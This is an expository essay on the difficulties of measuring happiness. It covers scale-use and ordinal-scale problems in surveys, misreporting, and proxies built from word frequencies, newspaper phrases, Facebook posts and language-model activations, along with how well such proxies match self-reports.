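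Small differences in wording can change what people think about when they answer. August Nilsson of Lund University and colleagues tested this for the Cantril Ladder in a 2024 experiment with 1,500 British adults. Each participant saw one version of the question and described in their own words what the top of the scale meant to them. With the original wording, 17.3% of the words were about power or money. Removing the ladder reduced this to about 11%, and also removing the words "top" and "bottom" reduced it to 7%. When the question asked about "the most harmonious life", the share was about 5%.

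The ladder image alone had a modest effect. The researchers trained a model to tell from a person's description whether the question had mentioned a ladder, and its AUC was 0.62. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. In every version of the question, most of the words people used were unrelated to power or money. Fewer than a third of those who saw the original ladder said they would want to be on its top step, which casts doubt on analyses that treat a move from 8 to 10 as an improvement for everyone.

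Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, asked respondents what they had in mind when they answered common happiness questions. Their interpretations differed from what researchers usually assume and varied between social groups. Small changes in wording brought people closer to the intended meaning, so at least this problem is partly fixable.

Differences in how people use the numbers are harder to fix. A person's reporting function is the rule they use to convert a feeling into a number. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, the numbers can be taken at face value only if this function is linear and comparable. Linear means that each extra point stands for the same increase in feeling, and comparable means that each point means the same for different people and at different times.

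In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's ratings are comparable by asking calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. Someone who gives higher numbers than other people on these questions probably does so on happiness questions too. Scale use differed substantially among about 3,350 online workers, and the differences were correlated with demographic characteristics. Like the farmers' inflated yields, systematic differences between groups don't average out in a larger sample.

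### Bond and Lang's argument

The economists Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that surveys almost never reveal which of two groups is happier on average, even if everyone uses the scale in the same way.

The General Social Survey, the main source of happiness data in the United States, asks whether people are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". These answers have an order but no built-in distances, so anyone who wants an average has to supply the numbers. Suppose everyone in group A is pretty happy, while group B is split evenly between the two extremes:

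| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if scores are 0, 1, 3 | Average if scores are 0, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Group B | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both sets of scores keep the order of the answers, but the first puts B ahead and the second puts A ahead. The groups tie under the usual scores of 0, 1 and 2, but nothing in the answers justifies preferring equal steps.

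Even when one group reports much more happiness than another, its average happiness can be lower, because each answer category covers a range of feelings. Suppose 30% of group C say they are very happy and 70% pretty happy, while 40% of group D say they are pretty happy and 60% not too happy. Let "pretty happy" run from 0 to 1 on some underlying scale. If everyone in C is just above the bottom of their category and everyone in D is just below the top of theirs, C's average is about 0.3 and D's is about 0.4.

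To rule this out without further assumptions, the higher group must have nobody in the bottom category, the lower group must have nobody in the top one, and the share of the higher group that is very happy must be at least as large as the share of the lower group that is pretty happy. Real data never come close to meeting these conditions. In an empirical appendix with the same title, Bond and Lang (2018) looked at 59 countries in an international survey with four categories and found only one empty category, in Malaysia, where none of about 1,300 people said they were "not at all happy". Even with that category empty, they couldn't rank Malaysia against any other country.

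Economists usually assume that happiness in each group follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. They can then use the share of people in each category to estimate the group's mean and its standard deviation, a measure of spread. If group A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5, group A appears happier.

Now suppose that true happiness is the exponential of this scale, e raised to the power of each person's value. Everyone stays in the same order and gives the same survey answer, but the distances at the top become much larger. The average of the exponential of a normal variable with mean m and standard deviation s is e^(m + s²/2), so:

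- group A: e^(1.0 + 0.5) = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5
- group B: e^(0.8 + 1.125) = e^1.925 ≈ 6.9

B now has the higher average, because its wider spread puts more people at the top, where the exponential stretches the scale most. The survey responses fit both versions equally well.

A gentler stretch of the scale is enough to reverse the ranking in this case. If happiness is e^(cX), where X is the original scale, the groups' order depends on m + cs²/2, where m is a group's mean and s is its standard deviation. This equals 1.0 + 0.5c for A and 0.8 + 1.125c for B, so B overtakes A once c exceeds 0.32. If the group with the lower mean has the smaller spread, a transformation that stretches the bottom of the scale also reverses the ranking. The ranking stays the same under every transformation only if the spreads are exactly equal, and Bond and Lang rejected equal spreads wherever they had the data to test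 them.

### Which findings they reversed

Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings and asked how far they had to skew the distribution of happiness to reverse each one. They compared that skew with the skew of American income and wealth. Both are skewed because a few people have a great deal, and wealth is more skewed than income. The table separates men from women for marriage, where their results differ sharply.

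| Published finding | Result on a stretched scale | Skew needed |
|---|---|---|
| Americans did not become happier as national income grew | Happiness rises with income | Less than income's, but slightly more for a statistically significant rise |
| Unemployment lowers national happiness about 1.7 times as much as inflation | The two do equal harm | Less than income's |
| Families offered housing vouchers for low-poverty areas became happier | Families without vouchers are happier | Less than income's |
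| Married men are happier than never-married men | Never-married men are happier | Less than income's |
| Married people with children at home are less happy than those without | Those with children are happier | Similar to wealth's |
| Happiness is U-shaped over life | The shape changes in several European countries | Similar to wealth's |
| Some countries are happier than others | Nigeria moves from 1st to 59th of 59 | Similar to wealth's, first one way and then the other |
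| Married women are happier than never-married women | Never-married women are happier | Extreme |
| American women's happiness fell relative to men's | It rose | Far more than wealth's |
| Disabled people are less satisfied with life | They are more satisfied | Far more than wealth's |

The abstract of the 2019 paper calls the transformations behind these reversals "plausible", which seems too strong for the last three rows. Bond and Lang find it easy to believe that disabled people are less happy on average under a broad range of scales. But they point out that they tried only one family of transformations, so a milder one from outside that family might also reverse a result. Stretching the top of the scale ranks single men as happier than married men, while stretching the bottom ranks parents as happier than non-parents, so a critic can't reverse every result with one alternative scale.

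Choosing a scale is also like choosing whose happiness matters most. Stretching the bottom of the scale gives more weight to the least happy people, who probably include many of the unemployed, so unemployment looks even worse. A government might prefer such a scale on moral grounds, but no survey could settle that choice because it is about values.

Bond and Lang then dropped the assumption that everyone uses the scale in the same way. They could test whether two groups had the same thresholds for each answer if the scale had four or more categories and they assumed a normal or similarly restrictive distribution. They rejected equal thresholds every time. Disabled people, for example, seemed to need less satisfaction before choosing the top categories. Some of their apparent adaptation to disability may therefore be a change in how they answer.

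### How close is close enough?

One way to avoid the problem is to compare medians. The median is the value of the middle person, and stretching a scale never changes who is in the middle. But on a three-point scale, the middle person in both groups will often answer "pretty happy", so the medians won't show which group is happier.

Most of Bond and Lang's critics accept the mathematics but question its practical importance. Numbers are cardinal if the distances between them are meaningful, and ordinal if only their order is. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that a choice between the two is too narrow, and that it is more useful to ask how close people's answers come to being cardinal.

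Kaiser and Oswald tested whether people's satisfaction ratings predict what they do next. They used about 700,000 observations from long-running surveys in Britain, Germany and Australia, and compared people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year with whether they moved, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital by the next. The less satisfied people were, the more likely they were to do these things. In nine of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction rating predicted the outcome better than a set of economic and social variables, though often by a small margin. For separations in Germany, for instance, the model using the rating explained 15.4% of the variation, and the model using the other variables explained 15.1%.

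The relationship was also roughly linear in most cases. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that people who rated their job satisfaction at 6 out of 7 had only a 10% chance of quitting. Kaiser and Oswald conclude that people somehow use a reliable numerical scale for feelings that have no units.

The results are strong evidence that the answers contain information. They also hold when the same person's ratings change from year to year, so they don't come only from some people habitually giving high numbers. The evidence for equal steps is weaker. Suppose the chance of quitting rises with the square of true dissatisfaction, and people also report the square of their dissatisfaction. A graph of quitting against reported dissatisfaction would be a straight line, although neither relationship is linear. Two curves matching this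 way across four areas of life would be a coincidence, but the data can't rule it out.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) instead measure how unequal the gaps between neighbouring answers on a scale must be to reverse a result. Their measure, C, is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the largest value it could have. C is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. The scores 0, 1, 3 from the earlier example have gaps of 1 and 2, so C is 0.33.

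Researchers can find the smallest change in the spacing of a happiness scale that would reverse which of two groups is happier on average by cutting the scale between each pair of neighboring answers. A group's average is the lowest score plus, for each cut, the gap in score between the two answers multiplied by the share of people above the cut. Suppose everyone in group A answers "pretty happy", while half of group B answers "not too happy" and half "very happy". A has more people above the first cut and B has more above the second, so the sizes of the gaps determine which group has the higher average. If one group has a larger share above every cut, no choice of gaps can reverse the result. In a survey of 1.2 million Americans, unemployed people did worse at every cut after adjustment for income, age and other characteristics.

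Bond and Lang would still not consider this result secure, because the method treats everyone who gives the same answer as equally happy. Unemployed people who answer 7 might all be a little happier than employed people who answer 7. Kaiser and Lepinteur reply that they collected life satisfaction both in whole numbers and on a continuous scale and got nearly identical results. They note that response times might also help. Liu and Netzer (2023) propose using them because people answer faster when their feelings are further from the border between two categories.

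To measure how unequally people space the numbers on the scale, Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States in April 2026. Participants rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then placed the numbers along a line to show how far apart they had taken them to be. The numbers started in random positions so that the screen didn't suggest equal spacing. The average C was about 0.17. Around a third of participants said they had meant the gaps to be equal, and very few had a C above 0.5. Other methods gave averages between 0.12 and 0.24. In one of these, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then gave it in ordinary units, which shows how they use a scale for something that has a true value.

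They then re-ran the regressions in 73 economics papers on well-being, which contained 28,522 estimated effects:

- Some bend of the scale could reverse the direction of about 60% of the effects.
- A bend with a C of no more than about 0.2 could reverse about 25%.
- Among the effects that the papers' conclusions rested on, such a bend reversed almost none that were statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

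The sizes of the effects were much less certain than their directions. In the American survey, assuming equal spacing implies that it would take about $226,000 a year to compensate someone on a median income for being unemployed. Allowing a C of 0.2 widens this to a range of $186,000 to $312,000. Bond and Lang had similarly found that a modest stretch of the scale changed the estimated trade-off between unemployment and inflation from 1.7 to 1.

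Kaiser and Lepinteur have probably answered the claim that happiness data can't support any comparison, at least for large effects. But the positions that people chose on the line are also self-reports, about distances between feelings that nobody else can observe. The method also transforms the scale in the same way for everybody, so it doesn't address groups that use the scale differently. According to the OECD, research over the past decade has shown that the data are meaningful for policy, and analysts can allow for differences in scale use without discarding the data.

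### Asking people whether they misreport

Even with a perfectly linear scale, people might not give the number that matches their feelings. They may want to seem cheerful, or may not want to admit disappointment to themselves. Andreoni and colleagues tested for this by asking people directly. Participants in a relationship imagined breaking up within the next week. They rated how happy they would actually feel two months later, and how happy they would say they were on a survey. Other participants answered the same two questions about the death of a loved one, a promotion or a dream job, and some answered about events they had recently been through.

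On a scale from 1 to 7, people expected to overstate their happiness by an average of 0.57 points after a breakup, 0.49 after a death, and 0.01 after a promotion. For breakups, 49% expected to overstate it and 13% to understate it. People who had recently been through a breakup gave a similar average, 0.61.

Because asking both questions in a row might prompt people to invent a difference, Andreoni and colleagues also compared people asked first about feeling with people asked first about reporting. The gap was still 0.73 for an imagined breakup, but it fell to 0.24 for real breakups, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size.

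People seem to overstate their happiness after bad events but not after good ones. Statisticians call measurement error differential when it varies systematically with another variable. If everyone overstated their happiness by half a point, comparisons between groups would be unaffected, but this differential error would make bad events look less harmful than they are. It could also exaggerate people's resilience. People commonly expect to feel worse after a breakup than people who have had one say they feel, and psychologists take this gap as evidence that people underestimate their ability to adapt. Andreoni and colleagues calculate that misreporting could account for 40% to 51% of the gap for breakups and 22% to 35% for deaths.

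They acknowledge that they can't validate their method directly, because true happiness can't be observed. Asking people how they would actually feel only produces another self-report, and people might be wrong about that answer, about what they would tell a survey, or about both. So they tested the method on coin flips instead. They asked 202 people to flip a coin ten times and report the number of heads, with a bonus of 10 cents for each head reported. Nobody could check an individual's answer, but a fair coin averages five heads in ten flips, and the reported average was 5.59. Another 212 people, asked what they would report in that situation, averaged 5.57.

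The close match suggests that people can be candid about their own dishonesty. But lying for a few cents differs from hiding grief after a death, and people may understand one better than the other. The test also required knowing the group's true average, and nobody knows the average happiness of recently bereaved people.

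## How is a proxy built from a difference between two distributions?

Nobody can check one person's happiness, but some comparisons between groups seem safe without checking. Bloggers who tag a post "happy" are probably happier, on average, than bloggers who tag one "sad". A modeller can turn such a comparison into a measure in three steps:

1. Choose two groups, or two periods, that probably differ in the hidden quantity.
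2. Compare how often something observable, such as a word, occurs in each.
3. Score each new case by how much more it resembles one than the other.

The result is a difference-based proxy. Building it requires only a record of which group or period each example came from, not a measurement of anyone's happiness.

### Happy posts and sad posts

Mihalcea and Liu (2006), in *A Corpus-based Approach to Finding Happiness*, used 10,000 posts from LiveJournal, a blogging site that let writers tag their posts with a mood. Half had the tag "happy" and half "sad". For 446 words that helped to separate the two halves, they calculated a "happiness factor", the percentage of the word's uses that came from happy posts. If the two halves contain about the same number of words overall, the factor converts directly into a ratio of frequencies:

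| Word | Happiness factor | Frequency in happy posts ÷ frequency in sad posts | Natural logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| yay | 86.67 | 6.50 | +1.87 |
| birthday | 78.37 | 3.62 | +1.29 |
| lunch | 73.02 | 2.71 | +1.00 |
| love | 48.7 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| hurt | 17.39 | 0.21 | −1.56 |
| crying | 5.50 | 0.06 | −2.84 |

"Love" has a neutral happiness factor because people write it in both moods. "I love it" has a factor of 85, but "I love him" has one of 37. In an older list of 1,034 words that volunteers rated for pleasantness, "love" ranks third. The correlation between the two scores is only 0.54 across the 101 words in both lists. This may be because the volunteers rated what a word refers to, while the happiness factor depends on the circumstances in which people write it. That explanation is simpler than Mihalcea and Liu's, which is that people are more honest in blogs than in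 focus groups.

### From word ratios to a score

The logarithm makes the ratio symmetric around 0. A word three times as common in group A as in group B gets +1.10, a word three times as common in B gets −1.10, and a word equally common in both gets 0. To score a whole text, a modeller can add up the values for its words. A post containing "birthday", "lunch" and "hurt" scores 1.29 + 1.00 − 1.56 = 0.73, which makes that combination about twice as likely in a happy post as in a sad one. The sum treats words as independent within each group, which isn't true of "happy" and "birthday", but it often sorts texts well. Mihalcea and Liu tested a classifier of this type on posts held out from its training, and it classified 79% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

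Modellers can also train a more flexible classifier to tell the groups apart, and it will learn the same ratio without the assumption about independence. A classifier trained with the logarithmic loss learns the proportion of A's among the examples with a given input x. By Bayes' rule, the odds of A are then:

(share of A's among cases with x) / (share of B's) = (frequency of x in A / frequency of x in B) × (size of A / size of B)

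Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the classifier's output on the log-odds scale is the log ratio plus the logarithm of the relative group sizes. *NAS-X* (2023) describes the second term as a constant that doesn't depend on x. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for checking the work of AI agents, divides out the group sizes to recover the ratio itself from an ordinary classifier.

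The constant doesn't change the order of the cases, but it has a large effect on their probabilities. Suppose 30% of group A and 10% of group B use a certain word. In a training set with 500 people from each group, 150 A's and 50 B's use it, so the classifier gives anyone who uses it a 0.75 probability of belonging to A. In a population of 1,000 where only 5% belong to A, 15 A's and 95 B's use it, so the probability is 15/110, or 0.14. Modellers often train on groups of equal size for convenience, and the resulting probabilities apply only to a population that is half A and half B.

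### Common words and rare words

Subtracting one group's word frequencies from another's can give a misleading list of the words that differ most, because very common words vary by large absolute amounts through chance alone. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared Democrats' and Republicans' speeches about abortion in the United States Senate in 1999 and 2000. Subtraction put function words at the top of the list, with "to" as a Democratic word and "the" as a Republican one.

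Ratios have the opposite fault of giving too much weight to rare words. The odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, which is informative, but the odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high. If only one party uses a word, the ratio is infinite, even if a single senator used it once.

One remedy is to add a small number to every count, which removes the infinities, and then divide each log ratio by its standard error, roughly the square root of (1/count in A + 1/count in B). If two groups say the same total number of words, a word with 6 uses in A and 2 in B has a log ratio of 1.10 and a standard error of 0.82, so it scores 1.3. A word with 600 uses in A and 200 in B has the same log ratio but a standard error of 0.08, so it scores 13.5. With this correction, Monroe and colleagues' lists captured the main lines of the debate, though some function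 words remained too prominent. Republicans spoke about the baby and the details of the procedure, and Democrats about women and their right to choose.

Monroe and colleagues object to using classifiers for this purpose because a classifier predicts party from words, whereas a senator's party influences the words. They are right if the aim is to describe partisan language, since we already know each senator's party. But someone building a proxy wants to score texts whose position is unknown, and so has to infer that position from the words.

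### The slant of a newspaper

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, built such a proxy for the political slant of 433 American daily newspapers. Newspapers don't register with a party, but members of Congress do, and their speeches in the chamber are recorded. In 2005, Republicans in Congress called the federal tax on inheritances the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The *Washington Post* printed "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", compared with 1.3 times as often for the *Washington Times*, which many people consider less liberal.

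To extend this comparison beyond one tax, Gentzkow and Shapiro selected 1,000 phrases of two or three words whose use differed most clearly between the parties. They used a chi-squared statistic, which takes sample size into account and so avoids phrases that one Republican happened to say once. For each phrase, they then fitted a straight line across the members of Congress:

phrase's share of the member's phrases = a + b × ideology

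They measured a member's ideology by George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the member's district or state. Finally, they looked for the ideology that best fitted each newspaper's own phrase shares, f:

slant = sum of b × (f − a) / sum of b²

In an invented example with two phrases, "death tax" has a = 1% and b = 4 points, and "estate tax" has a = 6% and b = −4 points. In a newspaper where "death tax" makes up 3% of the phrases and "estate tax" 3.6%, the first share implies an ideology of 0.5 and the second 0.6. The formula gives their average, 0.55. If the b values differed in size, phrases whose shares change more steeply with ideology would count for more.

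The index therefore estimates how Republican a newspaper's constituency would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress. It can rank newspapers against one another but, as Gentzkow and Shapiro note, can't compare them with "true" or "unbiased" reporting. It is also noisy. When they applied it to members of Congress, its correlation with the members' known ideology was 0.61. Squaring that gives 0.37, so if the index is equally noisy for newspapers, about 63% of the variation in their measured slant is noise. Its correlation with readers' ratings of newspapers on a media website was 0.40, although most newspapers had only a few ratings, and readers were rating the opinion pages as well as the news.

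Researchers can still use a noisy index to draw conclusions about hundreds of newspapers as a group if the noise is unrelated to what they are studying. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that the politics of a newspaper's potential readers explained about 20% of the variation in slant, while its owner's identity explained far less.

### Facebook's Gross National Happiness

The same idea works with periods in place of groups. Kramer (2010), in *An unobtrusive behavioral model of "gross national happiness"*, analysed the emotion words of about 100 million Facebook users from September 2007 onwards, and compared each day's use of positive and negative words with the usual level. In this case the lists of positive and negative words fix in advance which direction counts as happy. The formula is:

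score = (positive share − its mean) / its standard deviation − (negative share − its mean) / its standard deviation

Suppose positive words normally make up 5.0% of all words, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.2 points, and negative words make up 2.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. One day, the shares are 5.3% and 2.1%. The positive share is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 standard deviations above normal and the negative share is 0.1/0.1 = 1.0 above, so the day scores 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5. The score is positive even though people used more negative words than usual, because the rise in positive words was larger relative to its normal variation.

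The score must average zero over the period used to calculate the means, because deviations from an average always cancel out. If the positive shares on three days are 4.8%, 5.0% and 5.2%, the deviations are −0.2, 0 and +0.2 percentage points. If the whole country became gloomier and each share fell by one percentage point, the mean would drop to 4.0% but the deviations would stay the same. A score of 0.5 therefore places a day above the average day but doesn't show whether people were happy on either. Two countries that each used their own means would both average zero, even if one were much happier than the other.

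Kramer also had to decide how much each half should count. Dividing by the standard deviations gives the halves equal influence, but since negative words vary half as much in the example, one extra negative word then cancels two extra positive ones. Compare the invented day with another on which positive words make up 5.1% and negative words 1.95%:

| | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Positive half | +1.5 | +0.5 |
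| Negative half | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Score with positive words counting double | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Positive share minus negative share | 3.20 points | 3.15 points |

The second day is happier by Kramer's formula, and the first is happier by the other two. The posts and the arithmetic give no reason to prefer one formula, so a researcher would need an outside measure of happiness to choose.

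Kramer argues that the index represents "the overall emotional health of the nation", citing its peaks and valleys on culturally and emotionally significant days. Kramer also reports that people's use of positive and negative words varies with their self-reported life satisfaction, but this does not establish that the daily index follows the nation's life satisfaction.

### A comparison with a real zero

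Researchers can sometimes get more than a ranking from a pair of periods. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so chatbots contributed almost nothing to biomedical papers from earlier years. Researchers therefore know that the hidden quantity, the share of papers written with the help of a large language model (LLM), was about zero in those years.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, used this to estimate the share in later years. They started with 379 words, such as "delves" and "potential", that had become much more common since ChatGPT. For each word they fitted a straight line to its frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended the line to estimate how many papers would have contained it without LLMs. Call that expected share h, the share among LLM-assisted papers m, and the fraction of papers with LLM assistance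 β. The share of all papers that contain the word, q, is then a mixture:

q = (1 − β) × h + β × m, so β = (q − h) / (m − h)

Nobody can observe m directly, but it can't exceed 1, so β must be at least (q − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", and the earlier trend predicted 33%. LLMs therefore helped with at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of abstracts. To tighten this bound, Holzwarth and colleagues counted the papers that contained at least one word from a large set. Nearly every LLM-assisted paper contains at least one, so m is close to 1 and the lower bound is close to β. By this method, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from December 2025 had signs of LLM assistance.

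Their central assumption is that people writing without LLMs would have continued along the old trend. This would be wrong if people picked up words like "delves" from reading LLMs' prose, or began to avoid such words. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence of both effects and don't know which is stronger, but they expect both to be small. Surveys offer some support, including one from mid-2025 in which over 70% of researchers said they used LLMs for help with writing. Happiness has no comparable starting point, because there was never a year when everyone's happiness was known to be zero.

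### The assumption that makes it a measurement

A difference between groups becomes a measurement of happiness only if the groups differ in the observable solely because they differ in happiness. Put another way, among people who are equally happy, knowing someone's group shouldn't help you predict their words:

P(words | happiness, group) = P(words | happiness)

Suppose this holds, and that 6% of happy people and 2% of unhappy people mention sunshine in both groups. If 75% of group A are happy, 0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 2% = 5% of the group mention it. If 25% of group B are happy, 3% do. The ratio between the groups, 1.67, is lower than the ratio of 3 between happy and unhappy people because each group contains some of both. It is still above 1, which correctly indicates that happy people mention sunshine more often. A word more strongly connected to happiness would have a higher ratio.

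Suppose the modeller compares weekend posts with weekday posts because they assume people are happier at weekends. "Office" will be more common in weekday posts because people are at work, so the proxy will give a cheerful post about a new office a lower happiness score. The modeller can't detect this mistake from the word counts, because the ratio for "office" would be the same if people wrote the word because they were unhappy.

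Mihalcea and Liu took their classifier's 79% accuracy as a sign that the mood tags were reliable. But high accuracy shows only that the two sets of posts differ, and a classifier can also learn to tell cat owners' posts from dog owners'. The difference could come from mood, subject matter or the kind of person who uses each tag. "Shopping" has a factor of 80, so a contented person who never mentions shopping would score lower on their list than an equally contented one who does.

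The assumption also has to hold for the new cases. Gentzkow and Shapiro's method requires that newspapers' departures from the politicians' pattern be unrelated to how partisan the phrases are. The *Chicago Defender*, a historically Black newspaper, violated this so badly that its slant was more than 13 standard deviations from the average, and Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded it. A large share of its phrase count came from "African American", which strongly predicts liberal views in Congress but in the *Defender* presumably reflected the community it covered. Smaller errors are harder to spot. "Natural gas" is among the most Republican phrases on their list, so a newspaper in a gas-producing region would look somewhat more conservative just for reporting on local business.

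### Holding other things constant

The assumption is more believable when the groups are alike in other respects, so Monroe and colleagues compared speeches on a single topic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, went further by producing their own examples. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions. They then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The "happy" vector is the average activation on the happy stories minus the average across all the emotions. To score a new text, they multiply each of the model's activations on it by the corresponding number in the vector and add up the results.

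Because every emotion has stories on the same topics, differences between topics should mostly cancel out. Sofroniew and colleagues also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text. They acknowledge that some confounds from the stories probably remain, and stress that the vectors don't imply that the model feels anything.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, investigated one such confound, shared vocabulary, by repeating the procedure with fixed word vectors. A fixed word vector is a list of numbers that summarises which words tend to appear near a given word, and it stays the same in every sentence. The stories covered 12 emotions, and the instructions for writing them forbade the emotion's name and its direct synonyms. Averages of the word vectors still separated each emotion's stories from the rest with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. Stories about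 grief evidently share many words besides "grief", so banning the name doesn't prevent a proxy from relying on vocabulary.

This doesn't show that the language model's vectors capture only vocabulary. Barenholtz's comparison also excludes experiments that alter the model's behaviour. In one of these, Sofroniew and colleagues added the "blissful" vector to the model's activations while it processed certain activities, and the model then chose those activities more often. When they changed only the dose in a sentence about taking a painkiller, the activations changed too, which is hard to explain by shared vocabulary.

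Even carefully matched groups can give different proxies. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, applied the procedure to two smaller models, Apertus and Gemma, using one set of stories written by each. With either set, the main direction of difference between emotions correlated with human ratings of pleasantness, with peaks between 0.72 and 0.83. The second direction's correlation with ratings of intensity reached 0.41 and 0.45 in the two models with Gemma's stories, but no more than 0.21 with Apertus's.

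### Clear groups, blurry individuals

Two groups can clearly differ on average even when it is hard to tell from a person's score which group they belong to. Suppose scores in a happy group and a sad group both follow bell curves with the same spread, and the happy group's average is half a standard deviation higher. With 10,000 people in each group, that difference is about 35 times its standard error, which is far too large to attribute to chance.

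If we pick one person at random from each group, the happy person's score is higher by 0.5 standard deviations on average. Both scores vary, so the gap between them has its own standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. A gap of zero is therefore 0.5/1.41 = 0.35 of the gap's standard deviations below its average. Under a normal distribution, the probability that the gap is above zero, meaning the happy person scores higher, is 64%, so the AUC is 0.64.

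| Difference between averages, in standard deviations | AUC | People placed in the right group by the best cut-off (equal groups) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 69% |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 84% |

The marker words in biomedical papers have the same limitation. If LLMs helped with 68% of abstracts in December 2025, the mixture formula implies that 58% of the assisted abstracts contained the word "these", compared with 33% of the unassisted ones. Finding the word in an abstract raises the probability of LLM assistance from 68% to 79%, and not finding it lowers it to 57%. The word is useful for estimating the share of assisted abstracts across thousands of papers, but would be poor evidence against any one author.

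Combining many words, as Mihalcea and Liu's classifier did, separates the groups better, but a score that separates groups well may still order people badly within each group. Barenholtz found a similar problem when predicting the locations of places from their names. Word vectors and language models' activations both gave reasonable predictions, and the activations did better mainly because their predictions more often fell in the right country. Neither ordered places well within a country. Similarly, a score trained on happy and sad posts could separate elated writers from miserable ones without showing which of two fairly contented people is happier.

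## Do measures of happiness built from words match what people report?

Measures of happiness built from words match what people report in some settings but not others. In one online community, they very closely tracked the average mood that members reported each day. They predict an individual's life satisfaction much less well, and across American counties, scores from two widely used word lists correlate weakly and negatively with reported life satisfaction. The methods that do best on counties were trained on survey answers. All these tests use self-reports as the gold standard, so they can't correct flaws in the self-reports.

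### Facebook's index and life satisfaction

Kramer compared the tone of 1,341 Facebook users' posts with their answers to a life satisfaction questionnaire and found a correlation of about 0.17. A correlation of 0 means two quantities have no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means they fall exactly on a straight line when plotted. In a sample of this size, 0.17 is too large to be chance, but it is weak. If both quantities follow bell curves, picking the more satisfied of two people by the tone of their posts would be right about 55% of the time.

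The daily index's peaks on holidays are also weak evidence. People are probably happier then, but they also write "Happy Thanksgiving", which adds a positive word whatever their mood, unless researchers filter out greetings. The World Database of Happiness excludes *An unobtrusive behavioral model of "gross national happiness"* from its archive of findings on the grounds that the paper used no valid measure of happiness.

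Wang, Kosinski and colleagues (2012), in *Can Well-Being be Measured Using Facebook Status Updates?*, tested the index against people's own ratings of their life satisfaction. An average of 34 Facebook users completed Diener's Satisfaction with Life Scale each day for a year. The researchers compared the average scores with the index by day, week, month, quarter and half-year. The correlation was negative and not significant. Average satisfaction was higher when people used more negative words.

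With so few people a day, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 7 points on the 5-to-35 scale, while the true average for all users drifts slowly, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points over the year. The average of 34 people then has a sampling error of 7/√34 = 1.2 points, six times the movement it is supposed to detect. Even an index that followed the true average perfectly would show only a modest correlation with the daily scores:

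| Scores averaged by | Points in the year | People per point | Expected correlation for a perfect index | Correlation needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 365 | 34 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Week | 52 | 238 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Month | 12 | about 1,030 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Quarter | 4 | about 3,100 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Half-year | 2 | about 6,200 | always 1 or −1 | none is enough |

On these assumptions, the daily comparison would probably have detected a perfect index. An index with a true correlation of 0.5 would give values about half those in the fourth column, too low to be significant by day, week, month or quarter. The study is therefore good evidence against Kramer's claim that the index represents the nation's overall emotional health, if that means the index closely tracks life satisfaction, but weak evidence against a looser connection.

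Wang and colleagues conclude that the index is not a valid measure of mood or well-being. They didn't measure mood, so their data don't support the conclusion about it. Even an index that tracked mood perfectly would diverge from a life satisfaction scale, because the index would rise every weekend and the scale should not.

Studies that estimate well-being from social media commonly measure emotion in the text but check the results against life satisfaction. *Towards Well-Being Measurement with Social Media Across Space, Time and Cultures* (Kjell, Giorgi and colleagues, 2023) describes a review that found six studies estimating the well-being of whole regions this way. All six measured emotion, and five checked the results against life satisfaction.

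### Mood from one day to the next

*Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (Pellert, Metzler and colleagues, 2022) compared the moods reported by readers of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* with the tone of posts on the newspaper's discussion forum. For 20 days in November 2020, the newspaper asked its online readers about their mood and collected 268,128 answers, about 13,400 a day. The researchers scored 452,013 forum posts with a word list and a machine-learning model, and averaged the two scores. The correlation between the daily tone of the posts and the daily share of readers who reported a good mood was 0.93. Changes in tone from one day to the next explained 70% of the variation in the changes in mood.

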